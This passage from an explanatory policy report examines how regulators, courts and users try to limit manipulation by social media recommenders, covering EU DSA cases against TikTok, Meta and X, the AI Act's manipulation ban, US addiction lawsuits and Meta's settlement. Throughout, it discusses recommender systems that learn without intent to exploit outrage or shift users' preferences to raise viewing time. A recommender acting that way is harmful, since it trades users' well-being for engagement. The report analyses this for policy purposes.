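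Martin also describes a TikTok experiment that inspectors would have good reason to ask about. According to an internal review reported by Bloomberg, TikTok made changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. The control group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide.

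His death doesn't show what the safeguard would have done for him. But a control group of that size would let TikTok measure the safeguard's average effect much more precisely than any outside audit could. Keeping people in such a group also withholds protection from them, which becomes harder to justify once the company has reason to think the safeguard works.

### Meta and the limits of a broad law

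In July 2026, the European Commission made similar accusations against Meta. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (European Commission, 2026) describes failures to assess and reduce the risks of infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. The Commission says Meta disregarded available information about minors' use at night and ignored how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to compulsive use. It wants Meta to make its recommenders "less engagement-oriented", among other changes.

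Meta disagreed with the findings, saying they didn't properly account for its efforts to protect teenagers, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta found to breach EU laws with ‘addictive’ Instagram, Facebook designs* (2026). The Commission is separately investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram.

These cases may fail in court. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that an authority can punish a company only if the law makes clear what the company has to do. Articles 34 and 35 mention recommenders and well-being, but not autoplay, infinite scroll or optimising for engagement. The Commission could have issued guidelines on reducing these risks, as it did on protecting minors, but it accused individual companies instead.

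This objection is stronger against some parts of the cases than others. A company could reasonably say that Article 35 contains no instruction to turn autoplay off by default. It could less easily argue that it had no warning to look at compulsive use by teenagers, because it had a duty to assess how its recommender affects well-being. A more specific law would be clearer, but companies could avoid it by replacing a forbidden feature with another that has the same effect.

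According to Verfassungsblog, the preliminary findings are mainly a way to pressure companies to negotiate. A negotiated change could help users sooner than a long court case, but people outside the negotiations might never learn why the two sides thought it was enough.

### What the fine on X was for

The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA on 5 December 2025, when it ordered X to pay €120 million. Unlike the findings against TikTok and Meta, this was a decision that X had broken the law. It covered three breaches: misleading users about what the blue checkmark meant, failing to provide a working database of advertisements, and obstructing researchers' access to public data.

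None of these breaches was about manipulation by the recommender, although the last one affects researchers who study it. In *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, Fabbri (2026) reports that X approved no applications through its new form before 26 January 2024 and had rejected 95.8% of applications by May 2024. X rejected some researchers only because they were based outside the EU.

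X also had a free service that provided up to 1,500 posts a month, which is very little for an audit. Milli and colleagues' study of Twitter collected about 20 tweets from each of 806 people, or up to 16,120 tweets. Collecting that many through the free service would take almost 11 months. X also banned automated collection from its site, although the Commission considered such collection necessary for studying how X's recommender works.

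Fabbri notes that the Commission called these breaches "self-explanatory" and suggests that a case about addictive design may need other kinds of evidence. The fine therefore provides little evidence about whether confidential inspection can prove manipulation.

Several inquiries into X continued after the fine. *Brussels Fines Musk's X €120M, Firing Shot in Transatlantic Tech Showdown* (Jahangir, 2025) reports that two of them concerned how X's content and algorithms had changed since Musk took over. In January 2026, the Commission widened its inquiry into X's recommender to cover the switch to a system based on Grok. X has published much of that system's code, but the code can't show whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of using the system, which is the subject of the inquiry.

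The table compares the stages these cases have reached.

| Platform | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| X | Checkmarks, advertising database, researchers' access | Decision and fine, December 2025 |
| X | Recommender | Inquiry, widened in January 2026 |
| TikTok | Advertising transparency | Binding commitments, December 2025 |
| TikTok | Researchers' access to public data | Preliminary findings, October 2025 |
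| TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary findings, February 2026 |
| TikTok | Rabbit holes in the For You feed | Preliminary findings, November 2026 |
| Meta | Reporting illegal content and appealing against moderation | Binding commitments, November 2026 |
| Meta | Addictive design | Preliminary findings, July 2026 |

The cases that ended in a decision or commitments were about things that are comparatively easy to check from outside. For example, Meta agreed to let people reach its tool for reporting illegal content within two clicks, down from between 11 and 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Checking that a recommender has become less engagement-oriented is much harder than counting clicks. Meta's addictive-design case was still open when the company made those commitments, as TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows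 to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* reports.

The cases are also slow. In the checkmark case against X, about 17 months passed between the preliminary findings and the decision. At that pace, a decision on TikTok's addictive design would come in July 2027 and one on its For You feed in April 2028. TikTok could then appeal. A company can retrain a recommender many times in that period, so the Commission might rule on a system that had already changed.

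### Auditors who wouldn't judge

The yearly audits are supposed to provide an independent check in the meantime. In 2026, however, many auditors declined to judge matters that regulators were already investigating (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*).

KPMG, which audits TikTok, said it couldn't assess how the company reduced risks to minors, met its transparency duties or let users report illegal content. Deloitte excluded seven potential risks from its audit of Shein, a Chinese online shop. Some of these involved Shein's duties to explain its recommender and let users change it. Deloitte said the Commission's proceedings were confidential and it couldn't get all the relevant information.

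The auditors' position is reasonable, because if the Commission has seen documents that an auditor hasn't, the auditor could approve a safeguard and the Commission could then produce evidence that it failed. The DSA also allows auditors to leave something unjudged if they explain why.

But Article 37 gives auditors access to the company's data, and they don't need the Commission's file to test a button or examine a launch experiment. They could report what they found and say that the Commission might have more evidence. By declining to give any opinion, they leave the public without an independent one on the subjects that regulators consider most worrying. This could last for years, because each investigation can outlast several audits.

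Auditors sometimes criticise the companies that pay them. FTI Consulting rejected Pornhub's reasons for not checking ages across its whole site and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. FTI also found that AliExpress, an online marketplace, hadn't shown that its safeguards against illegal and unsafe products were effective enough.

Reports have also become harder to compare from year to year. In 2026, Meta combined its Facebook and Instagram risk assessments, making the total 45% shorter, and changed how it ranked risks. TikTok and Shein changed their scoring too. If a company's risk rating drops from medium-high to medium after such a change, readers can't tell whether users are safer.

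### Why the Commission keeps its evidence secret

The Commission generally treats the material it collects, including its requests to companies, as confidential. After fining X, it published a press release but not the 183-page decision. A committee of the US House of Representatives made the decision public in January 2026 while criticising European regulation.

EU DisinfoLab, a group that studies disinformation, had asked for the document. Alaphilippe (2026), who works with the group, reports in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* that the Commission cited companies' commercial interests, among other reasons, and said publication "could jeopardize the willingness of undertakings to cooperate". It still hadn't put the decision on its website at the end of March.

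This reason makes some sense during an investigation. A company will hand over documents more readily if it doesn't expect its rivals to read them, and the Commission may need the same company's help in its next case. The reason is less convincing once the Commission has imposed a fine, because companies are legally required to answer the Commission's questions, and the Commission can remove trade secrets from a decision before publishing it.

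The Commission also keeps its test methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for future tests. But it could publish the results of past tests, such as how often similar videos appeared and how much that changed after someone pressed "not interested", without describing the accounts it will use next.

### China's registry and France's criminal inquiry

Since March 2022, China has required any company whose recommender could influence public opinion or mobilise people to register it within ten working days of launching the service, whether or not anyone suspects the company of wrongdoing. The company must tell the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, what kind of algorithm it uses and what for, and submit an assessment of its own system. The regulator published its first list of 30 registered algorithms in August 2022, including some from ByteDance, Alibaba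 and Tencent.

The public sees only a short description of each algorithm. Regulators receive more information and can carry out inspections, but they must protect trade secrets. The same rules forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, so the registry is relevant to both efficiency-driven manipulation and political control.

A registry helps regulators find out which recommenders exist and whom to question about them, but it is less suited to detecting unplanned effects. In the Chinese bedtime campaign that Luo and colleagues studied, late-night viewing seems to have risen because the recommender learned from users' reactions to the reminders. A description filed at launch couldn't have included that effect. China's rules also require recommenders to promote the values the government favours, so inspection doesn't protect users from influence the regulator wants.

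In July 2025, the Paris prosecutor's office opened a criminal investigation into X over suspected manipulation of its algorithm and fraudulent extraction of data. X denied the accusations and called the investigation politically motivated. It said investigators had asked for access to its recommendation algorithm and to real-time data on users' posts, which it refused to give. In February 2026, investigators searched X's Paris offices.

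Criminal investigators can seize evidence that a company won't hand over, but their powers fit this problem badly because they are looking for an offence that somebody committed deliberately. Evidence that a manager had secretly ordered engineers to favour a political party would help to prove such an offence, but it probably wouldn't help to show that retraining had unintentionally taught a recommender to exploit people's anger.

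A search in Paris may also yield little if the company keeps its engineers and servers elsewhere. French investigations are normally secret while under way, so the public has to wait for a trial or an announcement by the prosecutor.

### What regulators know and the public doesn't

Inspection has replaced some of regulators' guesswork. In its case against TikTok, the Commission faults the algorithm for putting viewing time ahead of users' stated wishes, and names safeguards that it says don't work. This is more useful than a suspicion that a secret algorithm might be harmful, because it suggests what to change and what to measure afterwards.

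The published findings do not show efficiency-driven manipulation. They describe repeated exposure and harm to well-being, but not whether the feed changed what users wanted or whether TikTok gained viewing time because of those changes. The Commission can enforce Articles 34 and 35 without proving this, because they cover the risks a recommender creates, whatever the reason. But it could ask for the relevant evidence. If TikTok has kept two groups of users on different versions of the feed for months, the Commission could have TikTok test both groups on the same videos.

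Regulators also haven't yet shown in these cases that they can check whether a fix lasts. TikTok could satisfy the Commission by reducing the weight of viewing time, but the next round of retraining could add weight to another signal that goes with compulsive watching, such as replaying a video. The Commission would have to repeat its tests after each major change, or require TikTok to run them and submit the results for inspection.

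The public has gained much less. The Commission has said it thinks the "not interested" button stops working, but not how many videos its testers saw before that happened, or how the results varied between users. TikTok replies that the Commission has misunderstood its architecture, but has published no evidence that would settle the disagreement. A parent who wants to know whether the button will help a child has to decide which of them to believe, or find an independent study such as the one by Kaplan and colleagues, which used fake accounts and didn't cover videos about sadness or body image.

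## Can manipulation be limited without knowing how the algorithm works?

Governments can regulate recommenders without knowing how their algorithms work, just as a city can make bars close at midnight, or hold them responsible for harm to their customers, without knowing how they get people to drink more. Governments can restrict a recommender's design and data, ban certain effects, make companies pay for harm, or give users more choice. An official said the European Commission's case on TikTok's rabbit holes hadn't really needed the exact algorithm, which suggests that some of these measures are practical.

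### Feeds without profiling

Article 38 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's interests, behaviour or other traits. A platform could offer the newest posts from accounts the user follows, for example, or the most popular videos in the user's country. It doesn't have to make this version the default.

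Without a profile, a recommender can't work out how to influence a particular person. The simulated news recommender built by Kasirzadeh and Evans spent the first quarter of each session finding out which way a user leaned, and its later strategy depended on the result. A newest-first feed goes further than removing the profile, because it doesn't rank posts by predicted reactions and so doesn't reward changing users.

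A popularity feed is less safe because it doesn't use profiles. In the earlier retraining example, information from profiles could have stopped the recommender from showing everyone outrage. Without it, a feed that ranked videos by average viewing time would do the same. Article 38 therefore protects better against manipulation aimed at individuals than against a feed that pushes everyone in the same direction.

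Newest-first feeds reward people for posting often, and in the 2020 election experiment they showed users more untrustworthy content.

The option also does nothing for people who don't use it. When Gauthier and colleagues recruited American users of X in 2023, about three quarters were using the algorithmic feed, although X offered a chronological one. The sample covered one platform outside the EU, so it gives only a rough idea of how many Europeans would switch. Companies can also make the option inconvenient. Facebook and Instagram, for example, switched people back to the profiled feed when they reopened the app. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep their choice of a feed without profiling.

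### Laws on addictive feeds for minors

California and New York passed laws in 2024 that require platforms to get a parent's consent before giving anyone under 18 an "addictive feed". The laws define this mainly as a feed that selects or orders posts using information about the user or the user's device, with exceptions such as for posts the user has asked to see.

This definition depends on what goes into the feed and not on whether anyone becomes addicted, so a regulator can apply it without knowing the algorithm's objective. It is also very broad, so a recommender that picked mathematics videos to suit a pupil's level could count as addictive. But the definition would not cover a feed that showed every teenager the same alarming videos.

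NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged California's law as a violation of free speech. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let most of the law stand, including the restriction on feeds, but blocked a rule requiring platforms to hide like counts from minors by default. The court didn't decide whether personalised feeds in general are protected speech, because the answer could depend on how each one works. Meta, Google and TikTok filed their own lawsuits that November.

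A law that regulates feeds without requiring knowledge of how they work has led to an argument about how they work. In this case, though, the company has a reason to provide the evidence, because it may have to explain what its feed expresses and how if it wants a court to treat the feed as expression.

New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. The attorney general published draft rules in September 2025, which covered how platforms should establish users' ages. California's law will also require platforms to check ages from January 2027. Until then, it applies only when a platform actually knows that a user is a minor. Neither law limits personalised feeds for adults, or for teenagers whose parents agree to them.

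### Does the EU ban manipulation that nobody intended?

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation outright since February 2025. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The act's definition of an AI system covers software that infers recommendations from its inputs, so it can apply to recommenders. The ban on manipulative techniques has four conditions:

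1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The words "or the effect" in the second condition seem to cover efficiency-driven manipulation, where a recommender distorts behaviour without anyone wanting it to. But the word "purposefully" in the first condition could exclude it. On a narrow reading, a person must have chosen the technique in order to manipulate people, so the condition would not be met if a company's recommender learned the outrage strategy by itself.

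The act's introductory recitals, which guide courts but aren't binding, say that the company need not have intended to cause significant harm. They don't settle whether it must have intended to use the technique. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 support a broader reading, in which the ban can cover manipulative techniques that a system learned in training without its provider intending it. This reading fits the ban's purpose better, because otherwise a company would be in a stronger legal position the less it knew about what its recommender had learned. But the guidelines aren't binding either, and the courts have the final decision.

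Even on the broad reading, the harm condition excludes a lot. The recitals describe significant harm as an important adverse effect on people's physical or psychological health or their finances, including harm that builds up over time. A teenager whose feed contributes to an eating disorder would probably qualify, but someone who develops a taste for angry political videos and mildly regrets it probably would not.

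Small harms to many people are therefore hard to bring under the ban. Suppose a recommender leads each of 10 million people to spend 15 minutes a day on videos they later regret. Together they lose

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.25 \text{ hours} = 2.5 \text{ million hours a day}$$

but a court might not find that any one of them had suffered significant harm. The act does refer to harm to groups, which gives a regulator some room to argue that the total matters.

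A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It has the same harm threshold but doesn't mention purposeful techniques, so it may be easier to apply to a recommender that harms children.

### What the Los Angeles jury decided

Courts can also make companies pay after people have been harmed. Thousands of American lawsuits accuse social media companies of designing their platforms to encourage compulsive use. Judges are using a few as bellwethers, test cases that help both sides estimate what the others are worth.

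In the first, a woman known in court as Kaley, or KGM, said YouTube and Instagram had worsened her depression and other problems. Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* reports that she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. Her lawyers had to show that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her problems, but not that the platforms were the only cause. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life, and YouTube said she had watched its short videos for an average of only one minute a day.

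On 25 March 2026, the jury found both companies liable for negligently designing and running their platforms and for failing to warn adequately of risks they knew about, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. The verdict wasn't unanimous. The jury awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and another $3 million as punishment, with Meta responsible for 70%.

The verdict isn't final either. In June the trial judge refused to order a new trial, and in July both companies filed notices of appeal, as ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports. One likely issue on appeal is Section 230, a 1996 law that protects internet companies from liability for what other people post.

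Section 230 also limits what the verdict shows about recommenders. Because of it, the court told jurors to ignore the content of the posts and videos Kaley had seen. Her lawyers concentrated on features such as autoplay, notifications and endless feeds. But in the calm and outrage example, the features are the same in both cases, and the manipulation comes entirely from the recommender's choice of items. A jury that has to disregard the items would struggle to consider that kind of harm.

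### When liability changes the incentive

Liability can work without anyone outside understanding the recommender, because it makes harm expensive and leaves the company to find the cause. Suppose that changing users' tastes earns a company an extra $20 per user, and that each successful lawsuit costs it $6 million. Changing tastes stops being profitable if more than

$$\frac{20}{6{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{300{,}000}$$

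of its users win such a case. With one winner per 100,000 users, the expected cost is $60 per user, and the company would do better to change its recommender. It might then accept the 30% loss of engagement that Carroll and colleagues' penalty on preference shifts caused in their simulation. With one winner per million users, the cost is only $6 and the company has no financial reason to change anything.

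Few users are likely to win, because suing is slow and it is hard to prove what caused a person's depression. Lawsuits depend on serious individual harm, so they miss small regrets for much the same reason as Article 5. They can also discourage companies from studying how their products affect users. The jury held Meta and YouTube responsible for failing to warn about risks they knew of, so a cautious lawyer might conclude that a company is safer if it doesn't look for risks.

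The later cases have mostly ended without verdicts. In the next one, Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled and the plaintiff dropped the claims against Meta, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026). Two more teenagers' cases were due to be tried together in November, but Snap, the only defendant left, settled during jury selection. Novak Jones's *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that the first school district chosen for trial has also settled, and that lawyers expect the next test trials to begin in March.

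State governments have won larger sums. In March, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking state laws that protect children. A judge later added $567 million and ordered Meta to change its apps. Meta said it would appeal that ruling, according to The Pulse of NH's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction case* (2026).

### Meta's settlement with the states

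Every state except New Mexico and Florida joined a much larger settlement with Meta on 26 August 2026, eight days after their federal trial against the company began. Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years without admitting wrongdoing. The judge signed the agreement the same day, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

Under-18s will have a combined limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, and most parts of the apps will be closed to them from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Teenagers can also choose a chronological feed and turn off autoplay, and parents can make those choices for them.

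The two-hour daily limit removes part of the incentive to manipulate. If a teenager already spends two hours a day on the apps, making them want more gives Meta no extra viewing time. But if they spend 40 minutes, the recommender can still add 80 more.

The limit also doesn't affect what the recommender shows during those two hours. Anadolu Agency's *What will change for teens after Meta’s landmark settlement?* notes that Meta can keep its personalised recommendations, its targeted advertising and the algorithms behind its main feeds. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) objects that Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so designs that hold young people's attention are part of its business model.

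Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified at the trial, compared the time limit to allowing children two hours of cigarettes a day. In The Korea Times' *Time limits, midnight cutoff* (2026), he mainly objects that the agreement lets Meta define harm. He wants Meta "measured on effectiveness, not effort", and was happier with the part on checking ages because it includes independent tests and targets for how many minors the software may mistake for adults.

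The settlement could have applied that principle to recommendations too, for example by setting a target for the share of teenagers who say their feed keeps showing them things they don't want. An independent auditor will review Meta's compliance every year for five years, but only against what Meta promised.

About $5.3 billion of the money depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting similar protections and making their own payments. If Snap adopts the protections too, Meta's limits will tighten to one hour a day on each app. These conditions address a weakness of suing one company at a time, since a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can switch to TikTok.

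### Documents that came out in court

Lawsuits can also reveal what companies know. In American cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. According to EPIC, a privacy organisation, the states' claims relied heavily on Meta's own research and messages obtained this way, which showed that the company understood the risks its design choices posed to minors.

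The News International's *'Addictive by design'* reports that in the Los Angeles trial, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, acknowledged internal documents showing that the company knew children under 13 were using its app. When lawyers present such documents in open court, the public can learn what they contain and how the company explains them, which a confidential inspection does not allow.

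Discovery reveals more about what managers knew than about what a recommender did. It can produce launch tests, surveys and staff complaints, but not the results of experiments that nobody ran. The plaintiffs in the November case argued that minors and their parents still don't fully know or understand the platforms' "harmful algorithms", according to The Pulse of NH's *Jury selection set to begin in Los Angeles*. Their case settled before Snap's chief executive could testify. Settlements spare plaintiffs years of appeals, but the public loses the testimony and any documents the lawyers hadn't yet presented.

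### Privacy and user settings

Users might protect themselves if they could withhold their data or tell the recommender what they want. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt doubts that either would be enough.

Privacy is a weak defence, he argues, because people benefit a great deal from personalisation. YouTube's recommendations, for example, are much less useful in a private browser window. Most people won't accept a far worse product to protect themselves from a danger they can't see. Privacy also doesn't guarantee safety, as the popularity feed that favours outrage shows.

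The problem with settings is that few people change them. Steinhardt cites a paper on Netflix's recommender, according to which customers ask for as much choice as possible but respond better to a few attractive options, simply presented. Even keen users can't specify everything. If someone says they like *Firefly* and *Star Trek*, a recommender needs information from other people to guess whether they will like *Star Wars*. The recommender also makes most of the decisions before the user chooses anything, because it selects the options.

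The evidence on user controls mostly supports him. Kaplan and colleagues found that TikTok's "Not Interested" button gave their cloned accounts only limited protection. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated users struggled to steer research recommenders towards the films they wanted.

Users may have more influence as a group. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 recommender users and found that 32 had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to affect what other people saw. They then studied when coordinating these actions can help users with unusual tastes.

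Their model is a recommender that learns only the strongest patterns in a table of ratings. Suppose 90 people each give 10 popular books a rating of 5, and 10 people each give 10 obscure books a rating of 5. In the mathematics of such tables, the strength of each pattern is the rating times the square root of the number of people times the number of books:

$$5\sqrt{90 \times 10} = 150 \qquad\qquad 5\sqrt{10 \times 10} = 50$$

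If the recommender misses any pattern weaker than 60, it will never learn what the smaller group likes and will offer them popular books. But if enough of the other 90 people also rate one of the obscure books highly, they can strengthen the smaller pattern until the recommender detects it. Fedorova and colleagues saw a similar improvement when they trained a recommender on data from the book site Goodreads and simulated a campaign by fans of popular books.

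This is encouraging for people whose tastes the recommender overlooks, but it does little about manipulation. The campaign works by adding activity, so a platform that maximises engagement also benefits. Users who want to see less of something can't achieve that by clicking on it more.

### Competing feeds and rival auditors

Steinhardt thinks competition would help more. Shops also try to influence their customers, but a customer who dislikes one brand can usually buy another. There is only one Facebook, and its income comes from advertisers. If several companies offered their own versions of the Facebook feed, some might charge a subscription for a better one, and Facebook would have to match them. But each feed would need access to the same posts and friends, so governments would probably have to make platforms share data or work with each other's software.

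Outsiders already rank social media feeds on a small scale. Bluesky, a social network similar to X, has let people choose among feeds built by other users and developers since 2023. Piccardi and colleagues' browser extension re-ranked X's feed without the company's help. However, these examples don't show that people would choose rankings that manipulate them less.

Steinhardt himself expects competition to fail when harm is slow or hard to notice. He compares this to lead poisoning, which people can suffer for a long time without connecting it to its source. He also points out that products that exploit people's weaknesses often seem to beat healthier alternatives.

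The problem is worse when a recommender changes what users want, as in the calm and outrage example. A new user watches the calm feed for 10 minutes and the outrage feed for 8, which suggests they prefer calm. After one session of outrage, the same user watches outrage for 14 minutes and calm for perhaps 10. If they try a rival's calm feed at that point, they will probably find it dull and go back. Competition protects people best if they choose before a recommender has changed their preferences, or if they can compare what they wanted before with what they want now.

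Steinhardt suggests addressing harm that users can't see through a market for auditors, who would examine recommenders and report bad effects to the public. He points out that most people couldn't understand the audits or tell good auditors from bad ones, so he also proposes counterauditors, who would earn their living by exposing other auditors' mistakes. He doesn't know how to design the incentives so that the truth prevails, or whether such a system has ever worked in another industry.

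The dispute over the 2020 election experiments is a fair test of the idea. Bagchi and colleagues acted much like counterauditors when they pointed out that Meta had changed Facebook's feed during the study. They improved the public's understanding of the result, but they did so more than a year after it was published and relied partly on access to another Meta dataset. The two groups of experts then kept arguing in scientific journals, where few Facebook users would have followed them.

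### Who would measure the effects?

The main objection to all these rules is that someone still has to measure changes in people and show that the recommender caused them. If only the company can do that, enforcing a rule about effects still depends on information the company keeps secret. This problem is more serious for some rules than for others.

| Rule | What an enforcer has to find out | Who can find it out |
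|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | Whether posts appear in order and the setting lasts | Any user |
| Two-hour limit | Whether the app stops, and how many minors it treats as adults | Anyone with test accounts for the first; the company or its auditor for the second |
| Liability | Whether the platform was a substantial factor in one person's harm | A court, using that person's records and the company's documents |
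| Ban on harmful manipulation | Whether the recommender changed people's decisions and harmed them | Usually only someone who can compare large groups of users |

Outsiders can check limits on a platform's design almost entirely without its help. Enforcing a ban on harmful manipulation takes far more evidence, but measuring an effect requires less access than explaining it. A regulator could make a platform keep a small random group of users on a comparison feed, then report average night-time use and the share of users who regret their viewing, both for that group and for everyone else. The platform wouldn't have to reveal its code, learned weights or objective.

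The company's cooperation matters mainly because of the numbers involved. If daily viewing varies between people by a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the typical error in comparing two groups of $n$ people is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

If $\sigma$ is 60 minutes, an outside study with 500 volunteers in each group would have a typical error of 3.8 minutes and could easily miss a rise of 3 minutes a day. A platform with 100,000 people in each group would have a typical error of about 0.27 minutes and would clearly detect the rise.

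Such a comparison wouldn't show which part of the recommender caused the extra viewing, but a regulator may not need to know. If the law holds the company responsible for the result, its own engineers can look for the cause, using access that outsiders lack. The regulator would still have to check that the company reported its figures honestly. The regulator, not the company, would also have to choose the comparison feed, because almost any recommender would look harmless next to a feed full of outrage.
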